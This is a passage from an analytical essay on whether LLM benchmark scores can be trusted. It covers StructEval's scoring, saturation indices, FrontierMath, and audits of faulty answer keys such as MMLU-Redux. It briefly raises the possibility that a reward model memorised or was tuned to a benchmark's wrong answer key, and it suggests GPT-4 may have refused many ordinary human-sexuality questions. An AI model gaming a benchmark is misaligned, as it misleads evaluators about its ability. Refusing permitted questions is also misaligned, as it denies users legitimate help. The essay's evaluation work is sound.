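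The prompts used to write the items support this reading. Jiang and colleagues had a language model draft the items. Their sample prompt for conversion tasks includes a rule that XML should avoid attributes where possible and mark any unavoidable ones in a certain way, with an instruction to state this rule "implicitly in the paths". But the tested models don't see the paths, which are part of the answer key. Human reviewers later checked the items and may have added instructions to some, so the sample prompt alone isn't conclusive.

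Different layouts would also explain why the usual order of the models is reversed on XML to JSON, where Qwen3-4B scores 92.8 and Phi-4-mini 89.6, while GPT-4.1-mini scores 38.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 32.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash can probably read XML and write JSON, since it scores 99.8 on XML to CSV and 100 on YAML to JSON. It may have left out the outermost XML element, for example, which would change the address of every field in the file. This too is an inference, and the XML to CSV score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the CSV checks cover only column names.

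Tasks that start from CSV seem to have a related problem. The best scores are 58.5 on CSV to JSON, 72.4 on CSV to YAML and 29.6 on CSV to XML. A column named "discovery.location" can become a single field with that name, or a field "location" inside a record called "discovery". Jiang and colleagues count it as an error when Phi-3-mini fails to recover such hierarchies, and the column names do hint at them. But the commercial models convert nested YAML to nested JSON almost perfectly and still score below 60 on CSV to JSON, so the expected structure is probably hard to guess from the table. CSV to XML would add the ambiguity of XML, which may be why it has the lowest top score.

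In *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?*, a separate group (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) ran StructEval's text generation tasks for JSON, XML and YAML on eight open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, using the original scoring formula. On average, 98.5 percent of the XML files were valid, about the same as for JSON and YAML. But the scoring program found only 46 percent of the expected fields in the XML files, compared with 80 percent for JSON and 85 percent for YAML. Model size made little difference to the combined score on XML, which was 57.9 for Gemma 3 4B and 60.8 for GPT-oss 120B.

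Masciari and colleagues also asked the models to answer the same questions in TOON, a new compact format whose rules they explained in the prompt. GPT-oss 120B scored 83 on the JSON and YAML questions but only 61 on the XML questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 82 on the JSON questions, 79 on the YAML questions and 61 on the XML questions. Scores were therefore low on the XML questions even when the models wrote no XML. A problem in the lists of expected fields could explain this, though the XML questions might also require more complicated content.

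### Code that does not run and pages that stay blank

In the visual tasks, a model scores 10 if its code contains all the expected words but never produces an image. Qwen3-4B, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini score between 9.92 and 9.98 on text to Typst, so they almost certainly failed to produce a readable document on all or nearly all of the 50 items.

Weaker models did better on text to Typst. Phi-4-mini scores 42.2, and the open models average 26.9, compared with 18.5 for the commercial ones. One possible reason is that Typst accepts ordinary text as a valid document, so a plain page produces an image, while one wrong command in an elaborately formatted page means no image is produced. The scoring setup could also be at fault, for instance if it used a different version of Typst from the one the stronger models had learned. The published scores are compatible with either explanation,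 and they don't show that Phi-4-mini is better at document layout than GPT-4.1-mini.

On text to Mermaid, most open models also score around 10 or less, which suggests that very few of their diagrams rendered. The best score, 43.5 for GPT-4.1-mini, is harder to interpret because it could reflect errors in Mermaid syntax or diagrams that don't show what was asked. If the model's code always contained the expected words, it could have drawn 37 percent of the diagrams perfectly and failed to render the rest, or rendered every diagram but passed only 19 percent of the visual questions.

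A score of 30 can mean that the code runs and contains all the expected words, but the image fails every visual question, as a blank page would. Six of the 12 models score between 28 and 32 on text to Canvas (a way of drawing on web pages), as do three on text to Vue and five on Markdown to Vue. Blank pages could explain these scores, but this inference is less certain than the one about Typst, because a model that gets full marks on 22 percent of the items and fails to render the others would also average 30.

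Comparing the tasks that target Vue adds to the suspicion. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 29.7 on text to Vue, 31.0 on Markdown to Vue and 86.7 on HTML to Vue. Qwen3-4B scores 29.4, 34.6 and 83.1 on the same tasks. Both models can evidently write Vue code that displays a correct page. In the first two tasks, they may have written code in a form that the scoring setup couldn't display, such as a component without the page that should contain it. Llama 3 8B has the highest score on text to Vue, but the second-lowest aggregate score of all 12 models.

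Converting Matplotlib to TikZ looks more like a real difficulty, because it has the most items and its scores broadly follow the models' general ability. The open models score between 8 and 26, and five of the six commercial ones score between 37 and 42. Those five score 61 to 72 when they write TikZ from a description and 85 to 96 when they write Matplotlib, so they can write both languages but do much worse at converting one to the other. One reason might be that Matplotlib sets the scale, axis labels and legend position automatically, and a model that redraws the chart in TikZ often has to work these out without seeing the original image.

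Some failures show that a model didn't follow instructions but reveal little about its ability to handle the format being tested. Jiang and colleagues asked models to put their answers between an opening and a closing marker. On TOML to YAML, Phi-3-mini often garbled the closing marker, which contributed to its score of 26.5.

Anyone who reruns the benchmark can test these readings, because the evaluation program released by Jiang and colleagues saves each component of the score separately for every item. If the Typst inference is correct, for example, the rendering scores of those four models will be almost all zeros. No one has yet publicly confirmed these readings. The open-source software index ecosyste.ms recorded no open issues for the code in mid-2025, but the benchmark was only weeks old then and had hardly any users. The journal version adds the human check of visual questions but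 gives no comparable error rate for the expected fields in the text tasks.

### Similar averages, different profiles

These doubts matter for comparisons between models. On the 14 text conversion tasks, GPT-4o averages 73.95 and Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, averages 72.39. Despite these close averages, the individual scores suggest that the two models are not about equally good at converting data. In the table, the first seven tasks have a fairly clear correct output, and the other seven either produce XML or turn XML or CSV into a nested format.

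| Task | GPT-4o | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| YAML to JSON | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| JSON to YAML | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| JSON to CSV | 99.7 | 97.6 |
| XML to CSV | 99.8 | 90.7 |
| TOML to JSON | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| YAML to CSV | 100.0 | 84.1 |
| TOML to YAML | 97.4 | 61.8 |
| **Average of these seven** | **99.6** | **88.6** |
| JSON to XML | 69.8 | 61.9 |
| CSV to XML | 27.4 | 21.7 |
| YAML to XML | 48.8 | 48.3 |
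| CSV to JSON | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| XML to YAML | 44.3 | 60.0 |
| CSV to YAML | 43.2 | 66.2 |
| XML to JSON | 66.5 | 89.6 |
| **Average of these seven** | **48.3** | **56.2** |

GPT-4o is 11 points ahead on the first group and 8 points behind on the second, so these differences nearly cancel out. If the second group mostly measures whether a model happens to choose the expected layout, GPT-4o is clearly the better of the two models at converting formats.

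o1-mini has the best average on text conversion, 81.8, followed closely by Qwen3-4B with 81.1. Jiang and colleagues attribute these scores to strong reasoning abilities. On the first seven tasks of the same split, however, o1-mini and GPT-4o average within a tenth of a point of each other, and Qwen3-4B is about a point lower. o1-mini's eight-point lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from the second group, where o1-mini averages 64.

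Reasoning could still be part of the explanation. A model that thinks before it answers may be better at inferring which layout the test writer intended, a skill that people who convert files for a living also need. But that skill would differ from the ability to produce correct YAML, and the average combines the two.

Small tasks add noise to these averages. GPT-4o-mini leads GPT-4o by 3.3 points on visual conversion, and 1.4 of those points come from the React to Angular task, which has five items. A single failed page can lower a model's score on that task by up to 20 points.

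### Results for later models

The published results don't show whether newer models still score low on StructEval's hard tasks. All 12 models in the original tables are from 2024 or 2025. Masciari and colleagues published a rerun in January 2026, but they used no models newer than 2025 and tested only text generation. Their rerun covered none of the seven tasks on which all 12 original models scored below 50, because five of those tasks have visual output and the other two are conversions.

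The rerun shows that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. Both groups tested Qwen3-4B. Its score fell from 91.0 in the original study to 76.9 in the rerun on text to JSON, and from 71.2 to 52.9 on text to XML, but rose from 78.7 to 85.6 on text to YAML. Both groups used the same formula, so the differences probably come from how each group ran the model or from changes to the items or the scoring code. A newer model would have to score well over 10 points higher on one of these tasks before one could confidently attribute the improvement to the model.

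### From valid formats to correct values

In the StructEval text tasks that are saturated, the scores show that models can produce valid files with the expected fields. The published checks only look for the fields, so the information in them could still be wrong.

*Structure-BiEval* (2026) scores structure and content separately and gives an example of an error that can go undetected. A model writing a CSV file treated the comma in the number 20,590.90 as a column separator, which split one amount into two. The text still looked almost identical to the reference and scored high on a measure of word overlap. A check of the column names alone could also miss the error, since the names are unaffected.

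Other tests deliberately ignore content and measure only structure. Liquid AI's *ifstruct v1.0* asks for JSON or YAML with specified fields, data types, value ranges and numbers of entries. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement. Liquid AI set the difficulty so that leading models can get close to 100 percent, which makes the test more useful for finding models that can't yet follow a format than for ranking the best ones. Its checks are stricter than StructEval's and would reject the article with five authors and "soon" as its year.

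*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the values in a model's answer are correct. The model gets a source text, a question and a schema, which specifies the fields its JSON answer must have. The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of fields whose value exactly matches the reference. The benchmark has 5,000 items based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on scanned or digital documents and 115 based on recorded meetings. Models get the documents and meetings as text, so the test doesn't depend on their ability to process images or audio.

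Across 21 models, valid JSON was common and correct values were less so:

| Source | Best value accuracy | Model | Valid JSON from that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% |
| Documents | 67.2% | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% |
| Meetings | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% |

On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97 percent of its answers, but only 48.6 percent were correct in every field. Checking only the schema would have made the task appear solved.

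Forcing a model to follow the schema does little to make the values more accurate. Singh and colleagues tested three models on the meetings with the provider's schema enforcement turned on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of valid answers rose from 86.0 to 95.6 percent and value accuracy from 23.7 to 27.0 percent. For GPT-5.4, both figures fell slightly.

The low scores for value accuracy need the same scrutiny as StructEval's scores. Exact matching gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", and a list with the right entries in the wrong order can lose all its points. Singh and colleagues also report a softer measure that gives partial credit for shared words. On the meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 46 percent on this measure, almost twice its value accuracy. Much of the apparent failure on meetings may therefore be due to wording, although an answer can share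 words with the reference and still be wrong. For example, one model changed a target age range of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35".

The sample item for the Wikipedia passages suggests a ceiling well below 100. A model must say whether two film directors have the same nationality by filling in six fields: two names, two nationalities, a yes-or-no answer and a free-text explanation called "reasoning". If the scoring program compares that explanation with the reference word for word, as the definition of value accuracy implies, even a fully correct answer will normally get credit for only five of the six fields, or 83 percent. It is unclear how many items have such a field, but a shared ceiling would explain why the eight best models all score between 80.9 and 83.0 percent on this part of the benchmark. Label errors lower the ceiling a little further, since the researchers estimate that about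 3 percent of these items still contained mistakes after checking.

Value accuracy also depends partly on format, because an answer that violates the schema scores zero on every field. On documents, Gemma 4 31B leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 67.2 to 55.9 percent, but it also produced valid JSON in 99.5 percent of cases, compared with 78.6 percent for Gemini. Dividing value accuracy by the share of valid answers gives about 68 percent for Gemma and 71 percent for Gemini. Gemini's invalid answers may have been on the harder documents, in which case this calculation overstates its accuracy. Still, Gemma's lead seems to come mostly from following the schema, a skill that the benchmark's paper describes as nearly solved.

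Singh and colleagues work for the company that makes Interfaze-Beta, which ranked sixth of the 21 models tested. They turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, arguing that the answers are already in the source text and that companies usually run such jobs this way. The scores therefore reflect fast, cheap extraction, and models might do better with reasoning on, especially on long meetings.

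## How often and how fast benchmarks saturate

A survey of many benchmarks or a long record of a few can show how long hard tasks tend to stay hard, which StructEval's single set of tables cannot. Akhtar and colleagues surveyed 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks and kept those that at least five reports used and that had good public leaderboards. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, and ended up with 60 benchmarks, all text-only. By their measure, 29 of the 60 were saturated.

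### The saturation index

The measure uses the scores of the first and fifth models on a leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, and the number of items, n:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the usual standard error of the difference between two scores, but with √n in place of n. R is the gap between the two models' scores, measured in standard errors. S, the saturation index, is 1 if the models tie and approaches 0 as R increases. Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when S is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

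Suppose the first model scores 95 percent and the fifth 93 percent on a benchmark of 1,000 items. The formula uses the square root of the item count, about 32, so the standard error is 6.0 points, R is 0.34 and S is 0.89, which means the benchmark is saturated. If the formula used all 1,000 items instead, the standard error would be 1.1 points, R would be 1.88 and S would be 0.03, which Akhtar and colleagues would label low saturation.

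Some discount for related items is reasonable, but the largest correction Miller found only tripled the standard error. Replacing the number of items with its square root multiplies the standard error by 5.6 on a test with 1,000 items and by 10 on a test with 10,000.

The choice matters a great deal for the results. Akhtar and colleagues work through five benchmarks in detail, and one can recalculate their indices without the discount:

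| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

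Akhtar and colleagues sort the index into five levels, from very low to very high, and all five benchmarks change level. Three count as saturated with the discount, but only LiveBench does without it, and only narrowly. The figure of 29 out of 60 would probably be much lower with the full test sizes.

The discount also contradicts how Akhtar and colleagues describe their own examples. Their test treats the top models as statistically indistinguishable if the gap between them is below 1.96 standard errors. On Humanity's Last Exam the gap is 1.23 standard errors after the discount, so the leading models would count as indistinguishable, yet Akhtar and colleagues say the exam separates them strongly. Their description is correct if the full test size is used, which gives a gap of 8.7 standard errors.

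Some of the 29 benchmarks are stagnant, not saturated in the stricter sense. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, but its best models score only about 79 percent, which Akhtar and colleagues say looks like stagnation. More precisely, their headline result is that on about half of the benchmarks, the five best models scored close together relative to a generous allowance for noise.

### Which benchmarks saturate

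Akhtar and colleagues then tested whether saturation goes along with particular features of a benchmark:

| Feature | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 24 months, over 60 months | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated, not significant |
| Access to the test items | 56 public, 4 private | no clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | no clear difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
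| Items built from templates | 14 yes, 46 no | no significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Known quality problems | 40 yes, 20 no | more saturated with problems, but 21 months older on average |

A benchmark's popularity also made no significant difference to saturation after adjusting for age, whether measured by citations or by appearances in developers' reports. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

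The result on private tests has attracted attention because secrecy is the standard defence against contamination. In their slides for the ICML conference, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets first among the things that do not prevent saturation. The data can't support a claim that firm. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random will all be unsaturated about 6.5 percent of the time. So even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the difference would have missed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Another passage of the paper counts eight private benchmarks, which is better but still few. Secrecy may well slow saturation by a useful amount.

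The evidence that saturation rates increase as benchmarks age is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The average index is 0.51 for the newest group of benchmarks, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest, and the trend isn't statistically significant. The selection of benchmarks may hide a stronger trend, since old tests that developers had abandoned before 2022 were unlikely to be included.

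Age and test size had the most consistent effects when Akhtar and colleagues put all the features into one regression. The effect of test size comes largely from the index's formula. With scores of 95 and 93 percent again, the index is 0.97 for a test of 100 items and 0.70 for one of 10,000.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmark items regularly. This may reduce contamination, but LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which both add new items over time, still have saturation indices of 0.99 and 0.77.

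### The age of unsolved benchmarks

Of 52 benchmarks, 27 were saturated under Deveci and Ataman's 80 percent rule. The share is about half in both surveys, but this is partly a coincidence because they measure different things.

Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 came out in 2025 and eight in 2024. The other two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, are older and test multimodal reasoning. Models had most often passed 80 percent on mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, and commonsense and logical reasoning. They had passed it much less often on programming and tool use.

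The survey supports the claim that old tests in current use are nearly all solved, but it doesn't establish that almost every benchmark is solved within two or three years, or measure the share of all hard tasks that are eventually solved. The 52 benchmarks are ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose to report, and companies have good reason to pick new tests on which their models still have room to improve. Deveci and Ataman found that developers often drop a benchmark after one of their models does well on it. Developers may also quietly drop tests on which progress has stalled, and those would be missing from the list of old unsolved benchmarks.

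### BIG-Bench and its replacements

Srivastava and colleagues released BIG-Bench in June 2022, in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, with more than 200 tasks from some 450 contributors. They wanted to collect tasks beyond the reach of the language models of the time, but the best model in the paper already beat the average human rater on 65 percent of the tasks.

In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (October 2022), Suzgun and colleagues took 23 of the tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them and evaluating logical expressions. Earlier tests had asked models to answer at once. When Suzgun and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex model example solutions that worked through the steps first, it could already beat the average human rater on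 17 of the 23 tasks. Codex's average score rose from 56.6 percent when it answered at once to 73.9 percent with the worked examples.

The remaining gains on BIG-Bench Hard came from better models. In June 2024, 20 months after the benchmark appeared, Anthropic reported a score of 93.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Kazemi and colleagues responded in February 2025 with *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, which replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The word-sorting task, for instance, now uses an alphabet with some letters moved. The inputs are longer, and most problems need more steps. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8 percent, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 44.8 percent. Both figures are harmonic means, which a few very low task scores pull down sharply. Reasoning models have had extra training in working through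 a problem at length before they answer, the method that first produced high scores on BIG-Bench Hard.

The low scores on the replacement tasks cast doubt on how well models had mastered the originals, since a model that has mastered sorting should be able to sort with a slightly different alphabet. But the new tasks are also longer, so small error rates per step compound. Comparing the two benchmarks can't show how much of the drop comes from incomplete mastery and how much from the added length.

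Akhtar and colleagues, oddly, name BIG-Bench Hard as an expert-written benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. A benchmark can count as unsaturated on their index even when the top score is above 90 percent. BIG-Bench Hard has about 6,500 items, and if the best model scores 93.1 percent, the index falls below 0.7 once the fifth-best model trails it by roughly 2.6 points. Their other example is ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five recent models that score between 97.5 and 98.5 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI.

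### Competition mathematics by difficulty

Items within one subject also saturate at different times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated problems from three 2025 mathematics competitions on a single difficulty scale. The easiest, rated 2, are the opening problems of the AIME, an American high school contest. The hardest, rated 9, come from the US and international olympiads, where contestants write full proofs.

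The results run up to August 2025. Several models scored above 95 percent at every rating from 2 to 5. At rating 6, the best score was GPT-5's 69 percent. GPT-5 solved each of those problems in at least one of four attempts, so it could solve them, but not reliably. Results at rating 7 were similar. Unreleased models from several companies had solved both of the 2025 international olympiad problems rated 8. No model had solved a problem rated 9.

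Saturation therefore spread to higher difficulty ratings, which an average over all the problems would have hidden. There is very little data for the highest ratings, though. Epoch AI had two problems rated 9 from 2025 and added a third from 2024, which Google's Deep Think failed in all ten attempts. Problems with the same rating are evidently not equally hard for models, since Deep Think also failed all ten attempts at a 2024 problem rated 8, even though a stronger version had solved both 2025 problems with that rating.

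The latest models almost certainly no longer fail every olympiad problem rated 9. They solve most of a set of research-level problems that take specialists hours or days, and GPT-6 Astra has proved results that no mathematician had proved before. Those problems differ in kind from olympiad questions, but it would be surprising if a model could solve them and still solve no problem rated 9.

### FrontierMath

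Those research-level problems come from FrontierMath, which for some months looked like the best example of a persistently hard benchmark. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written hundreds of new, unpublished problems, each with an answer that a program can check and that a model has less than a 1 percent chance of guessing. Six leading models, given plenty of time and the ability to run code, each solved less than 2 percent of the problems. The same generation of models scored over 90 percent on older mathematics tests. The mathematician Terence Tao thought that, in the near term, solving the problems without a true expert would take a graduate student's knowledge combined with AI and algebra software.

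Epoch AI later added Tier 4, which has about 50 even harder problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the best score on it was 6.3 percent, from OpenAI's o4-mini, and that most leading models scored zero. Later that year GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A second run also solved six, and the two runs together solved eight different problems.

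By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57 percent of FrontierMath's problems at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that about 20 percent of the problems were out of reach for models at the time, assuming conservatively that 10 percent had errors. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that in early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on Tiers 1–3, the original and easier part of the benchmark, and 38 percent on Tier 4.

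On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350. At launch, a second review of a sample had put the error rate at about 1 in 20. So for a year and a half, FrontierMath had many times more errors than its makers believed, and some of its apparent difficulty came from errors in the answer key or the wording. It is hard to say how much, because an error in a problem doesn't always change which answer counts as correct.

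The corrections don't explain most of the later rise, however. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, the ceiling would have been 62 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent would correspond to about 61 percent on the sound problems. On the corrected Tier 4, OpenAI gives these scores:

| Model | Tier 4 (v2) | Problems solved out of 41 |
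|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages and the 41 remaining private problems. OpenAI calls Tier 4 saturated, and for GPT-6 Astra it clearly is, with only one problem left to solve. By Akhtar and colleagues' index, Tier 4 is far from saturated, at about 0.18, because the fifth model trails by 24 points. Both descriptions are fair, because Tier 4 can still show that Opus 5 is weaker at this kind of mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra's four-problem lead over the Fable models is too small to be statistically reliable, and no future model can beat it by more than one problem.

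The evidence suggests that contamination isn't the main cause of the high FrontierMath scores, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has many of its problems and solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55 percent of those that Epoch AI had held back. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic doesn't have this access, and its models also scored above 85 percent.

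### How long hard tasks lasted

Here are four of these tests, each with an early and a later score. The early scores for MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, come from the papers that introduced the two tests, as Akhtar and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% (GPT-2, 2021) | 99.2% (o3, 2025, on 500 of the items) | about 4 years |
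| BIG-Bench Hard | 56.6% (Codex, October 2022) | 93.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) | 20 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | under 3 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (o4-mini, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | about 14 months |

Despite the striking contrast between MATH and Tier 4, these four benchmarks can't establish that saturation is getting faster, because four cases are too few and all were selected because they saturated. In some rows, the later score is also just the latest available result and doesn't mark when the benchmark saturated.

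The cause of the gains is clearest for BIG-Bench Hard, where changing the prompt alone produced most of the early improvement. No experiment separates the causes for the mathematics tests. Only one of the four models that Besiroglu and colleagues name from the 2024 launch, o1-preview, was a reasoning model. All of the high scores since then come from reasoning models, and Epoch AI's standard setup lets them use up to a million tokens per problem and run code while solving it. Larger models and better training data presumably contributed as well.

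Humanity's Last Exam may be at an intermediate stage of saturation. Leading models scored below 10 percent when it came out in 2025, and OpenAI now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0 percent with tools. Fable 5 and Opus 5 are within 1.4 points of that, which is about the size of the standard error, while GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2 percent. Three models from one developer are too few to show that scores have stagnated, but if other models also stop near 65 percent, the exam's highest achievable score will need closer study.

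### Retiring the classic format

By May 2026, Epoch AI had concluded in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that the usual style of reasoning benchmark was finished. These benchmarks pose plain-text problems that human experts can solve in a few hours, with answers that are easy to mark. The main example is GPQA, which lasted well but is now clearly saturated. The latest scores in OpenAI's table support this, with the five best models on GPQA Diamond scoring between 93.7 and 96.0 percent. On a test of 198 questions, that 2.3-point gap is about one standard error, even without any discount for test size.

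The article proposes dropping at least one part of the recipe by using images, setting much longer tasks, accepting answers that need expert judgement, or asking for things that no human can do. In one image test, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40 percent on this task, which people seem to manage in well under half an hour. Such tests may not last long either. The article suggests that ARC-AGI and other game-like tests arguably belong in this category, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. On a test of tracking connections through very long texts, which would count as a longer task, one model had already raised the best score from below 40 to 80 percent.

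Epoch AI took the last option itself in September 2026 with *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked them for significance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

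These low scores depend heavily on the protocol. With more attempts and larger budgets, the same model solved five problems. Writing a proof in Lean can also be far more work than finding it, so a model could in principle find a proof and still score zero. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library didn't yet contain.

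Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The 17 can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's two solutions, because they aren't one model's score under the $300 limit. But they leave Epoch AI with fewer problems for fairly testing future models, because published proofs will end up in training data. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out any problem that was solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. As people and models solve more problems, the test will shrink and the standard error of each score will grow.

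## Audits of the questions that models still get wrong

When scores level off below 100 percent, the most direct way to find out why is to examine the remaining questions individually. An auditor collects the questions that strong models keep failing, has experts solve them again, and counts how many failures were caused by errors in the benchmark. For programming problems, the experts also check whether the automatic tests reject working solutions. StructEval's tied XML scores suggest that the marking may be faulty, but only this kind of audit could confirm it.

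### Why failed items contain so many errors

The items a model fails are much more likely to be defective than the test's items overall. Suppose a test has 1,000 free-response items and the answer key is wrong for 80 of them. Models rarely match a wrong key by luck, so almost any model will fail those 80. Better models fail fewer of the other 920, so the defective items make up a larger share of their failures.

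| Accuracy on sound items | Sound items failed | Faulty items failed | Faulty share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 80 | 15% |
| 95% | 46 | 80 | 63% |
| 99% | 9 | 80 | 90% |

The test's defect rate is 8 percent in every row. If an audit finds that defects in the benchmark cause most failures, that share partly reflects how strong the models are and doesn't apply to the test as a whole.

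Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, measured this effect using answers from 114 models to about 21,000 multiple-choice items. They dropped items on which the models' answers were uninformative, such as those that every model got right. For each of the remaining 19,164 items, they fitted two curves, one in which models end up agreeing with the answer key as they get stronger and one in which they end up disagreeing with it. The second curve fitted better for 874 items. GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models, classed 81 percent of these items as mislabelled or lacking a clear best answer, compared with 3 percent of the rest. This check is somewhat circular, because strong models judged items that had been flagged on the basis of strong models' answers.

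### A ceiling set by errors

In the invented test, the answer key is wrong on 80 of the 1,000 questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would score 92 percent. To score 95 percent, a model would have to give the key's wrong answer on at least 30 of those 80 questions, even if it got the other 920 right. A model that doesn't know the answers is unlikely to match the key's errors that often, so a score above 92 percent may mean that it has memorised the key.

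Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (one that scores other models' answers, usually for training), agreed with the answer key on 78 percent of the detected mislabelled items, compared with 38 percent for similar models. It may have learned the key's errors, but they couldn't tell whether the test items had leaked into its training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

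Milder faults lower the maximum score by less. If each of the 80 faulty items out of 1,000 had two equally good answers instead of a wrong key, a perfect model would match the key on about half of them and score about 96 percent. A good model may also lose no points on an unclear question if the intended reading is obvious. Subtracting the defect rate from 100 can therefore underestimate the maximum score.

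### MMLU-Redux

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked a random sample of questions instead of those that models got wrong, so their results can be used to estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, a set the researchers call MMLU-Redux. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. Where possible, they also looked up the question's original source. More than 9 percent of the 5,700 questions had a fault. The researchers estimate that the rate for all of MMLU is 6.49 percent.

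In MMLU's virology section, 57 percent of the sampled questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong option in the answer key. Many of those were simple questions, which suggests that MMLU's makers made mistakes when extracting them from a textbook. One faulty question involves sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Ten leading models scored between 55 and 60 percent on virology overall but between 86 and 93 percent on the sound questions, so the subject had looked like a weak one for language models mainly because of its answer key.

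Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors change which models rank highest, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology on all questions and first on the sound ones. Only 43 of the virology questions were sound, so the difference between 93 and 86 percent is three questions. The first ranking also covers dozens of models, and the second only ten.

Another of their examples probably has a different cause. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91 to 43 percent when they counted only the sound questions. Removing faulty questions could cause that drop only if more than four fifths of the questions were faulty. It seems more likely that the model refused many questions in one of the two runs, or that a content filter blocked them.

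In professional law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence of memorisation. That is plausible for formal logic, where many answer keys are wrong, but less convincing for law. A typical faulty law question doesn't say that it is about US law, and a model that assumes it is can still reach the expected answer.

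### Platinum benchmarks

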